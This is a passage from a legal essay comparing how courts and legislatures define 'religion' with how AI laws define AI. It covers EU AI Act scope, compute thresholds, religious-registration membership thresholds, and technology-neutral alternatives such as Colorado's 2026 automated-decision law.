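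Timing is another obstacle, because Article 86(1) did not apply until August 2026, long after both disputes began, and the rules on high-risk systems start later still. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Adam Leon Smith, May 2026) argued that neither reference could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86, and treated both as undecided. EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending in August.

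The Sofia court referred further questions in the Yettel dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected the request that December as manifestly inadmissible because it did not adequately explain why an answer was necessary or how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). A national judge who refers a question must therefore show that the case depends on the answer.

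### American agencies after Loper Bright

In the United States, federal agencies used to have more power over statutory definitions than the Commission has over Article 3(1). Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency responsible for it. An agency could have decided whether a word like "learning" covered a regression, and revised that decision when the technology changed.

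The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The fisheries agency had based the rule on an unclear statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider an agency's view, especially if it draws on expertise and has stayed consistent, but they need not accept it. An American agency's interpretation of "AI" is therefore now much like the Commission's guidelines, which courts may consider but are not bound by.

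Nicholas Garcia, in his introduction to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, concludes that legislators have to get definitions of AI right in the statute, because they can no longer pass the job to agencies. This is good advice, but the reason he gives goes too far, because Roberts accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a particular term. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. But Congress can no longer leave a word vague and expect judges to accept the agency's interpretation.

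More exact wording is harder to misread but goes out of date sooner. For example, the OECD added "content" to its list of outputs in 2023, but the definition Congress adopted in 2020 still lacks it. Congress could have avoided this without relying on *Chevron* by fixing the definition's purpose and outer limits in the statute and requiring a named agency to keep the list of outputs up to date.

Delegation carries the risk that an agency under pressure will make a bad deal, as the Scientology settlement illustrates. A company with enough lawyers can apply that pressure. If Congress gives an agency the power to define AI, it should also require the agency to publish its rules and explain its reasons, as American administrative law generally does for regulations but not for settlements.

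### Whether case law can keep up

English law took forty-three years to overrule *Segerdal*, which the Supreme Court did in *Hodkin*. Case-by-case refinement at that rate would be too slow to be useful for AI, but much of the delay came from the structure of the courts, since the trial judge in *Hodkin* had to follow *Segerdal*. In the European Union, a trial judge can refer a question directly to the highest court, as the Sofia judges did, and an answer has recently taken about a year and a half on average.

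The larger problem is that few cases may reach the courts. A religious group that the law excludes has a strong reason to sue, which is why there are so many decisions on Scientology. A company will go to court only if an authority insists that its product is AI, and the authority must first find the product. People whom the product turns down for a loan or a job seldom know that there is anything to challenge.

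A quick decision also matters less for some questions. Whether fitting a logistic regression counts as inference will be the same question in 2030, and a judgment then would still help European banks. The same is true of expert systems and route planners. The guidelines' reliance on how long a method has been used is an exception, since a judgment based on a method's age would go out of date.

Case law is much less suitable for deciding which uses of AI are dangerous or how capable a model must be before it needs extra scrutiny, because the answers can change during a lawsuit. The Act sensibly lets the Commission revise them by delegated act, although even that takes months. Courts can probably keep the definition in Article 3(1) up to date if suitable cases reach them, but not the parts of the Act that depend on what the newest systems can do.

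Under EU customs law, an importer who is unsure how to classify a product can ask a national customs authority for a binding ruling without waiting for a dispute. The ruling normally lasts three years, and the authorities publish it in a shared database without confidential details. A lender could similarly ask for a ruling on whether its credit model is an AI system, and the expiry date would force someone to reconsider the question.

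Firms that expect an unwelcome answer would not ask for a ruling, and national authorities would sometimes disagree, as customs authorities do, but at least the disagreement would be visible. If the German authority ruled that a plain logistic regression fell outside the definition and the Irish authority ruled that it fell inside, a bank operating in both countries would have a good reason to go to court, and the judge would have a question to refer that the Court of Justice could hardly avoid answering.

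## Narrower definitions and numerical thresholds

The banks' dispute over logistic regression matters so much because one definition decides whether the AI Act applies to their credit models at all. A legislature can make each definition matter less by using several terms, each with its own scope and consequences. American law does this with religion, and most recent AI laws do it too.

### Several legal meanings of "religion"

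US tax law distinguishes churches from other religious organisations. A missionary society or Bible publisher can be exempt from income tax as a religious charity without being a church. Churches also have less paperwork and some protection from audits. The IRS may open a tax inquiry into a church only if a senior official reasonably suspects a problem, based on facts recorded in writing. Because of this distinction, judges could decide in 2010 that the Foundation of Human Understanding was not a church without having to say that its listeners had no religion.

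Since 1972, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has defined an employee's "religion" to include "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief". It also lets a "religious corporation, association, educational institution, or society" prefer employees of its own faith, but courts read that phrase more narrowly. An accountant's Sabbath can therefore count as religion even though her devout employer's firm does not count as a religious corporation. The difference makes sense because accommodating her usually means changing the rota, while exempting the employer would let the firm turn applicants away for their beliefs.

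A 2000 statute that protects prisoners, and congregations in planning disputes, is also broad. It covers any exercise of religion, "whether or not compelled by, or central to," a system of belief, so a prisoner who wants to fast on an extra day does not have to show that his scripture requires it. But both statutes only settle which practices count once a religion is present. Neither sets out what makes a belief religious, so a court would still need *Seeger* or a factor test for the environmentalist who wants time off for his forest vigil.

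It is harder to give "religion" two meanings under the Constitution, because the First Amendment uses the word once to cover both establishment and free exercise. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote in a 1947 dissent that the word "governs two prohibitions and governs them alike". Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, proposed in 1978 that courts treat anything arguably religious as religion in free exercise cases, and anything arguably non-religious as not religion in establishment cases. A secular humanist could then claim an exemption from the draft without exposing school textbooks to a ban for promoting secular humanism. Some textbooks in Alabama were banned for a time on that ground.

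Judge Adams rejected Tribe's double definition in *Malnak*. Traditional religions are exempt from some regulation but cannot receive government support, and the reverse is true of secular movements. Tribe's proposal would have given groups between the two both advantages. Transcendental Meditation, for example, might have claimed religious exemptions while public schools paid for its courses. Tribe abandoned the proposal in the next edition of his treatise.

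Adams's objection is strong because the two rules balance each other, and a group that picks a different meaning for each upsets that balance. AI statutes rarely contain rules that balance each other this way. If a research agency funds a statistical model as AI and a safety regulator treats the same model as ordinary software, the developer gains no advantage that harms others, provided there is a reason for each law's definition.

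### Which terms carry the duties

The Commission's guidelines on Article 3(1) acknowledge that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the AI Act. Most duties depend on narrower terms:

| Term | How the law identifies it | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (EU) | The capacity to infer and the other elements of Article 3(1) | Support for staff's understanding of AI |
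| High-risk AI system (EU) | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Competent performance of a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
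| Frontier model (California) | A broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations | Public disclosures and incident reports, with further duties for large developers |

The terms overlap because a model is a component of a system, and the system is the product people use. The handbook by Adams and colleagues gives an example from a 2025 article by Claire Boine and David Rolnick, in which a schoolteacher decides to mark essays with a general-purpose chatbot. Scoring students' work is a high-risk use, so by giving the chatbot this new purpose, the teacher or the school might become the "provider" of a high-risk system, with duties that legislators designed for a software company. The teacher knows almost nothing about how the model works, and the company that trained it cannot foresee every use.

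Using more terms creates more boundaries to argue about, though a mistake at any one of them usually has smaller consequences. A developer who wrongly concludes that its model poses no systemic risk still has to document the model and summarise its training content. This helps the banks less than it helps model developers, because a credit model has to qualify as an AI system before it can qualify as a high-risk one.

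### The narrowed "safety component"

In 2026, the European Union narrowed one of these terms, "safety component", to exclude features for convenience or performance. The vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) uses two factory programs to illustrate what now counts as a safety component. A program that detects dangerous overheating and shuts the equipment down qualifies, but one that reduces energy consumption does not, because its failure would only waste electricity.

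A manufacturer cannot avoid having its product classed as a safety component by describing it as an energy saver, because a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. If the energy program also sets the pressure in a boiler, and a wrong setting could burst a pipe, it is still a safety component. This seems well drafted, because a company has far more control over a product's stated purpose than over what happens when the product breaks.

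The same amendment stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, so an AI-controlled industrial press may have to meet similar standards under a different law. The amendment also created a class of "small mid-cap" companies, which can use simpler documentation. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million.

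The legislators left the scope definition in Article 3(1) unchanged and instead corrected for over-inclusion where it imposed costs. None of the eight changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concerns Article 3(1), and the list does not include the exemption for simple credit models that the European Central Bank had requested.

### Counting computation

Definitions of general-purpose and frontier models rely partly on the amount of computing used in training, which developers can estimate before they start. A language model contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total number of operations is therefore roughly 6 × parameters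 × tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The EU's lowest threshold is 10^23 FLOP, and this model's training used 63 times that amount. Under separate Commission guidelines, which set the threshold, a model probably counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training exceeded that figure and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only an indication. Adams and colleagues note that the Commission excludes models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or compose music, even above the threshold, because they do too few kinds of task. A model below the threshold can count if it is unusually versatile.

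The next threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk. The example model falls 37 per cent short, and would have crossed the threshold if its developer had used about 24 trillion tokens. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can still designate a model below it under the factor test in Annex XIII. This avoids much of the unpredictability of a factor test, since most cases require only a compute figure and only a few require weighing the factors.

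California's threshold is 10^26 operations, about sixteen times the example. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer of frontier models is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, and it must then also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said he wanted to regulate "a small number of well-resourced companies".

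Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties. California accepts this gap to protect small businesses, though few of them could pay to train a model with 10^26 operations.

A numerical threshold has advantages over terms such as "infers" or "could lead to superintelligence". Two engineers with the same records should calculate nearly the same figure without needing a theory of intelligence. The developer can also learn which duties it will have before training begins.

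### What the count leaves out

The compute figure works as a proxy for capability only as long as more computing means a more capable model, and that connection can be loose. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the model performed about as well as leading American models of that year on many tests.

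Developers can also improve a model after training. A model that works through a problem at length before answering uses more computing at that point, and Adams and colleagues doubt that California's definition counts this computing. They point to other omissions. A company can use a large model's outputs to train a small one, which gains some of the large model's abilities with much less computing. Several small models can work together. Much of a product's ability may also come from the software around the model, such as tools that let it search the web or run code.

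California's threshold counts later modifications, which closes part of this gap. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release, so California's approach is less of an advance on earlier thresholds than the handbook suggests.

Some systems can cause harm with little computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected a judgment that a narrow biological model could be dangerous even if it was small. A computing threshold would not help against discrimination, because a credit scorecard that treats applicants unfairly can run on an office laptop.

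Any published threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A company that would otherwise have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might use 0.9 × 10^25 instead and put the savings into methods that the count misses, which would not make the public any safer.

A fixed threshold also becomes both over-inclusive and under-inclusive over time. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 FLOP with models that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods will meanwhile produce more capable models below the threshold. California requires its technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, and the European Commission can change the number by delegated act. A law that uses a computing threshold seems to need one of these arrangements.

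A compute threshold can reasonably determine which developers have to test their models and report the results, because including a developer by mistake creates some paperwork but also produces information, but the threshold would be a bad basis for declaring a model safe.

### Counting believers

Several European countries use numbers to decide which religions receive official status. Austria and the Czech Republic have two levels, while Slovakia has one:

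| Country | Members or adherents needed for basic status | Needed for fuller privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 300 | 0.2 per cent of the population, about 18,000 people |
| Czech Republic | 300 adults | 0.1 per cent of the population, about 10,500 people |
| Slovakia | 50,000 adults | No separate level |

In Austria and the Czech Republic, basic status gives a religious group legal personality, so it can own a building or sign a contract in its own name. Higher status brings privileges such as teaching religion in state schools. Both countries also make groups wait, usually for years, before they can get higher status.

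Slovakia requires a group to have 50,000 adult members before it can register as a religion. The threshold was 20,000 until 2017. The Slovak National Party, which proposed the increase, said openly that it wanted to stop the spread of Islam as well as keep out mock churches. Slovakia has only a few thousand Muslims, too few to register, so they organise through a civic association. Most churches that had already registered also have fewer than 50,000 members, but the law lets them keep their status.

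The European Court of Human Rights has objected more to waiting periods and political discretion than to minimum membership numbers. In 2008 it ruled for Austria's Jehovah's Witnesses, who had waited about twenty years for legal personality and then faced another ten before they could seek full recognition. The court accepted that a long wait might be reasonable for a new and unknown group, but not for a religion well established in Austria and abroad, especially as Austria had recognised the Coptic Orthodox Church by a special law after a much shorter period.

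In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary, which had removed the official status of many churches and made them seek it again through a two-thirds vote in parliament. The Court held that a state must give religious communities a way to obtain legal personality, but need not give them a special public status. If it does grant special privileges, it must do so neutrally. On this reasoning, the Austrian and Czech systems are easier to defend than the Slovak one, because they at least let a small group obtain legal personality as a religion. Whether registering as a civic association is an adequate substitute in Slovakia would depend on what that status prevents Muslims from doing.

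### When a number is a fair proxy

The amount of computing used to train a model partly determines what it can do, so a compute threshold has some connection to the danger the law addresses. A membership threshold for religion lacks such a connection, because the number of people who share a belief does not make it religious. Free exercise also protects individuals, and a woman whose congregation has forty members suffers as much from having to break its rules as a member of a national church would. Small and unpopular groups probably need that protection most, since they have few votes, but a membership threshold excludes them. A compute threshold instead excludes the models that a frontier law has least reason to regulate.

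Neutrality adds a further difficulty for religion. A requirement of 50,000 members applies in the same words to every newcomer, but the Slovak legislators knew which faiths could not meet it and excused those that were already inside. Courts have reason to look behind a rule that appears neutral, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Catholic Charities* (2025). A model has no claim to equal respect, so nobody has to ask whether 10^25 FLOP insults the models above it. (The companies that build them can complain of unfair treatment, but theirs is an ordinary commercial complaint.)

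Collecting the number is also more intrusive for religion than for AI. Slovakia's rule requires tens of thousands of adults to declare their faith to the state, which members of a distrusted minority may be afraid to do. An AI developer only has to disclose a figure from its engineering records.

Even so, a numerical threshold can be fair when a benefit depends on scale. A state school cannot hire a religion teacher for every faith with one pupil. But the relevant number is then the pupils of that faith in the school or district, and a national total is a poor substitute. A minimum of 300 adherents can also be a modest check that a religious body has members besides its founder.

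Numerical thresholds can be just as misplaced in AI law. A compute threshold in New York's hiring law would have exempted nearly every tool the law was meant to subject to audits, because ranking job applicants takes very little computing. The legislators who chose 10^25 and 10^26 were concerned with risks they expected to grow with a model's abilities, and those thresholds are defensible only in laws that address such risks.

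### Definitions copied into laws with other aims

Purpose-specific definitions work only if drafters use them for their intended purposes, and drafters often do not. Adams and colleagues, who edited a handbook, heard from legislative staff about how they work and found the same wording repeated across laws with very different goals. Almost every American definition of AI derives from one of four earlier texts. A drafter who copies one may not see which limits elsewhere in the original law made its wording tolerable.

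The often-borrowed definition of AI in the 2018 defence statute is broad. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the statute, explains that this breadth let one senior official oversee many kinds of project and supported funding requests for all of them. If a contractor labelled ordinary software as AI to win funding, the department might waste some of its budget. In a statute that imposes penalties, the same breadth could make a company liable for software that the legislature never considered.

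Colorado's 2024 AI law shows a safer way to borrow a broad definition. It adopted most of the OECD's 2023 wording, although it aimed to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. The law placed most duties on systems used in "consequential decisions" in those areas, and excluded calculators and spell-checkers unless they made such decisions. Another state that copied only the definition would lack these limits.

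Biden's revoked order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its ability to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Deception mattered there only as a way of escaping oversight. Later drafters could have used this limit, which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to lack. According to the Congressional Research Service, an executive order of June 2026 added another federal category, "covered frontier models", which it makes subject to voluntary national security oversight without requiring a licence.

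Dillon made the same mistake with religion when he carried the *Segerdal* test into charity law. Toulson was more careful in *Hodkin* and tied his description of religion to the 1855 Act. Others can still copy that description, but the tie to the Act gives them reason to check whether it fits. AI statutes could make such limits more explicit by including a sentence beside each definition stating which harm it is meant to address.

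### A new name for the old definition

Drafters can also borrow an existing definition by referring to it, even when they change the term it defines. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 already defines as artificial intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the order changes federal terminology but not the legal scope. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

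Federal agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov website on 2 October and none on 29 October. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the State Department was still using both terms on a single page in December. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

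A product's name does not yet affect a company's legal duties. *Malnak* treated Transcendental Meditation as a religion although its leaders rejected the word, and a program that predicts which tax returns contain errors is no more powerful because a press release calls it Super Intelligence. But the name can mislead people who read only the press release. In the industry, and in Sanders and Casar's bill, "superintelligence" means a system that at least equals human abilities across many fields. The bill would make such systems illegal in the United States, but federal agencies could keep buying the product called Super Intelligence to sort their mail.

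The legal scope could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days to draft a statutory definition of Super Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that he must also consider whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI. The draft was due on 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the term's meaning.

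If Congress amended the 2020 definition, laws that refer to it would stay up to date, but their scope could change without anyone having reconsidered their aims. State laws that had copied the wording would keep the old version, which would slowly become obsolete. Legislators who refer to a definition can prevent accidental changes by citing the text as it stood on a particular date, though they then have to remember to update the citation.

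## Writing the law without the definition

A law that does not need a definition avoids the damage a copied one can do. Courts and legislatures have often granted or refused believers protection without deciding what religion is, and some scholars think they should always avoid the question. Legislators have the same choice with AI, because many of the harms that worry them would matter regardless of what kind of software caused them.

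### Deciding the case on another ground

A judge can assume that a claimant's beliefs are religious and ask whether the claim would fail anyway. Carl Olsen, a priest of the Ethiopian Zion Coptic Church, asked the DEA to exempt his church's use of marijuana, as it already exempted the Native American Church's use of peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. The agency accepted, for the purposes of the case, that Olsen's church was a genuine religion with marijuana as its sacrament. In *Olsen v. DEA* (1989), Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg upheld the agency's refusal on practical grounds. Olsen's church used marijuana throughout the day, whereas the Native American Church kept peyote for ceremonies. Marijuana also had a much larger illegal market. Between 1980 and 1987, the DEA seized more than 15 million pounds of marijuana and about 19 pounds of peyote.

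This approach lets a judge avoid deciding whether a priest has a religion, but it works only if his claim fails for another reason. If Ginsburg had thought the exemption workable, someone would have had to decide which groups of marijuana smokers could use it.

Firms can take a similar shortcut under the AI Act. A shop that doubts whether its ice-cream sales forecast is an AI system can assume that it is, check that sales forecasting is not a high-risk use, and leave the question unresolved. A bank cannot do this with a credit model, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

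### The same law for everyone

Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon, which fired them for taking peyote at a Native American Church ceremony. The state refused them unemployment pay. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the right to free exercise does not excuse anyone from a neutral law that applies generally, such as Oregon's ban on peyote. (Eddie Thomas had won his unemployment pay nine years earlier, but refusing to make tank turrets is not a crime.)

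Giving nobody an exemption removes the need to decide who is religious, but it also takes the exemption away from believers. Scalia admitted that small faiths would suffer most, because they would have to persuade legislators to accommodate them, and he called this an unavoidable consequence of democratic government. Congress disliked the result, and three years later, in 1993, it passed a statute requiring a strong justification for laws that burden religion. That again made it necessary to decide what counts as religion. The statute no longer binds the states, but it still binds the federal government, and the church in *O Centro* relied on it to keep using its tea.

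The Supreme Court is now considering how general a law must be to qualify under *Smith*. Colorado pays for children to attend public or private preschools, which must give every family an equal opportunity to enrol, whatever its religion or sexual orientation. Some Catholic preschools want public money while admitting only families who support Catholic beliefs, including those on sex and gender. According to SCOTUSblog, a federal appeals court ruled against them because it found the conditions neutral and general.

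The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 order accepting *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* limits the case to two questions. The first is whether a challenger must show that officials had unlimited discretion to grant exceptions, or that they exempted identical secular conduct. The second is whether an earlier ruling on school funding displaces *Smith* only when a government explicitly excludes religious institutions. The Court declined to consider the preschools' request to overrule *Smith*, although CBS News notes that Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch have suggested overruling it.

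The justices heard the case on 3 November 2026 and seemed likely to favour the preschools, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*. *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the preschools point out that Colorado lets others give priority to disabled or low-income children. Colorado replies that those preferences are consistent with its rules against discrimination.

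Everyone in the case agrees that Catholicism is a religion. The dispute is over which secular exceptions are similar enough to matter, much like the dispute over medical psilocybin in the Singularism appeal. If the Court counts more exceptions as similar, fewer laws will qualify as general, more believers can claim exemptions, and judges will more often have to decide whose claims are religious. Scalia thought the broadest version of this right to exemptions would lead to "anarchy", as Ford (2026) recalls in *Will the Supreme Court Forsake Antonin Scalia's Warning?* A legislature can keep its law general by granting no exceptions, or by abolishing an exemption for everyone, as Wisconsin tried to do in a tax case. But most legislatures want some exceptions.

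### Religion or belief

European human rights law protects "religion or belief", so claimants with secular convictions need not present them as a religion. In *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982), two Scottish mothers objected to schools hitting children with a leather strap. The state had a duty to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the mothers' objection qualified. To qualify, a conviction needed a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. It also had to concern a weighty aspect of human life, deserve respect in a democratic society, and be compatible with human dignity and the child's right to education.

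A British employment judge turned these phrases into a checklist in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, believed that people had a moral duty to limit climate change, and alleged that the company had made him redundant because of it. To qualify for protection, a belief must:

- be genuine;
- be a belief and not merely an opinion based on the information now available;
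- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- be sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with other people's fundamental rights.

Nicholson's belief could qualify, and so could that of the environmentalist who wanted time off for his forest vigil.

But tribunals still have to decide which beliefs qualify. In 2022 one of them ruled that supporting Rangers, a Glasgow football club, was not a protected belief, although the claimant had followed the team for 42 years and compared going to matches with going to church. That seems sensible, and a test based only on devotion would struggle to reach the same result. Other results look more arbitrary. Tribunals have protected ethical veganism but not vegetarianism, partly because people become vegetarians for many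 reasons, although people join churches for many reasons too. The requirement that a belief be "worthy of respect" would also trouble an American judge, because it comes close to official approval of some beliefs. A later British ruling, however, limited it to excluding extreme views such as Nazism.

### The case against the category

The logical argument for abandoning the search for a definition is George Freeman's claim that religion has no essence. He listed typical features, such as a supreme being, a moral code, rituals and a sacred text, but thought no single one was necessary, so some borderline cases may have no correct answer.

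Winnifred Sullivan, a scholar of law and religion, makes a more practical argument in *The Impossibility of Religious Freedom* (2005). The city cemetery in Boca Raton, Florida, allowed only flat grave markers, but Christian and Jewish families put up crosses, statues and other decorations. They sued when the city wanted the decorations removed, and Sullivan testified for them. The judge heard several experts on religion and decided that the decorations were personal preferences, not requirements of the families' faiths.

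Sullivan replies that most modern believers practise religion in this way, choosing their own practices, often without consulting clergy or scripture. Protecting only what an institution requires would leave many of those practices unprotected, but judges would have no way to limit a right that covered whatever a person considers religious. She concludes that courts cannot fairly enforce a right that depends on a practice being religious, and that people might be more equal without such a right.

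Judges can resolve the first half of her dilemma by asking what the claimant sincerely believes, as *Thomas* and *Amselem* require. Florida's highest court likewise held in the cemetery case in 2004 that a practice need not be compulsory to be religious, though the families still lost because the court thought the rule about flat markers did not burden them enough. The second half is harder to resolve, since a judge may accept that a claimant is sincere and still be unsure whether the belief is religious.

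In *Liberalism's Religion* (2017), the political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that "religion" stands for several different interests, and that each law should instead name the one it exists to protect. An exemption from a general duty should protect people's integrity, meaning their ability to live by the commitments they consider most important, whether or not those involve a god. A rule against established religion has other purposes, such as stopping officials from justifying laws by reasons that only believers could accept, or from treating some citizens as inferior. A church's freedom to choose its clergy protects its members' ability to run their association according to its own teaching.

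Laborde's approach is the strongest version of the case for doing without a definition, because it gives legislators something to write instead. Under it, the pacifist Elliott Welsh would have kept his exemption without anyone calling his ethics a religion, and secular humanism in textbooks would raise a separate question. But a judge would still have to decide whether breaking a particular rule threatens someone's integrity, which is no easier to see than an ultimate concern. More people could also ask for exemptions, so legislatures might grant fewer.

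American judges face another obstacle, because the First Amendment uses the word "religion" and they cannot delete it. Rogers (2026), in *Brief of Dr. Richard Rogers as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, filed in the Colorado case, argues that the clauses can have no legal effect unless the Court defines the word. He wants the Court to use its original meaning, and stresses that the founders' generation presupposed a Supreme Being. If judges made that a requirement, they would again exclude Buddhists. His argument that the Court must define the word is better than his proposed definition, but it applies only to people who must interpret an existing text. Legislators drafting an AI law can choose their words, so Laborde's advice is more useful to them than to the justices.

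### Rules that do not mention AI

Many laws already apply regardless of the technology used. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether the lender relied on a loan officer, a logistic regression or a neural network. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on "automated processing", so in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice did not need to ask whether the credit agency's score came from AI.

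Nicholas Garcia recommends considering this approach in the closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues. He argues that AI makes some risks larger or harder to see but seldom creates them, since discrimination, deception and unsafe products are all older than computers. He also warns that naming a technology in law can favour the version legislators know. American legislators wrote early telephone law on the assumption that each call would occupy its own circuit, and regulators then had trouble classifying networks that send data in packets. Garcia does not oppose all definitions of AI, but he advises first asking whether a law's aims really depend on capturing AI.

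In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They complain that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person posting with the help of a phone might count as one. They mainly recommend that lawmakers "regulate verbs, not nouns". A 2016 federal statute against ticket touts does this by prohibiting people from getting round the purchase limits on ticket websites. Touts break the law whether they do this by hand or with a program, and the effect on concertgoers is the same.

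When a law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would have courts do it case by case, and they offer six functional criteria. This approach is less attractive for the AI Act because few of companies' classification decisions will reach a court.

Schuett also thinks legislators should avoid the term "AI". He proposes that they start from a particular risk and define its main source. That source may be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), a use such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving objects in the physical world. Definitions by technique could repeat the problems of Annex I, but definitions by use are more promising. The EU could have applied its rules on credit scoring to any software that scores borrowers. The same duties would then have applied to both of Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards,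 regardless of who had chosen the income bands. However, the rules would also have covered some very simple programs, including a lender's spreadsheet.

Britain has tried to regulate AI without a general definition. Its 2023 policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and left existing regulators to apply five broad principles in their own fields. Weitzel counts it among the few policies that acknowledge the difficulty of defining AI. Of his hundred policies, 32 contain no definition, but many of these are non-binding declarations or strategies, which have little need for one.

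Later British statutes have mostly described what a product does. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car is self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people rights over significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". In July 2024 a new government promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill to impose them by the end of 2025. The government would find it much harder to keep that promise without specifying which models the requirements cover.

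### From AI to automated decisions

Another group of laws replaces "AI" with a broader term, as European law replaced "religion" with "religion or belief". The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have covered "automated decision systems". A 2022 version included any system, software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision. Critics complained that this would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello, who wrote the chapter on the bill in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, agrees that it would but defends the breadth, because a spreadsheet can do serious harm if someone uses it to decide who gets a home. The bill limited its scope by covering only large organisations and "critical decisions" in areas such as jobs, credit, housing and health care. It never passed, but its definition has needed no update for chatbots, unlike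 the OECD's.

Colorado has moved from the first kind of law to the second. Its 2024 AI law, which borrowed the OECD's definition, never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that, as the National Law Review points out, does not use the term "artificial intelligence". The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It excludes calculators, databases, firewalls, spam filters and similar tools.

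This definition would clearly cover both scorecards, as well as a hiring tool that applies a checklist somebody wrote by hand. It would not cover a sundial, which processes no personal data.

So much software meets the definition that the law needs another limit. Its duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the result, and that clerical uses do not count. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day, 1 January 2027, set a higher bar. Consider again the recruiter who sees a ranking of two hundred applicants, looks at their CVs and interviews the top ten:

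| Law | When it applies to the ranking | The likely result |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The score is the only factor, outweighs all others or overrules a human conclusion | Outside, if the employer says the CVs mattered as much |
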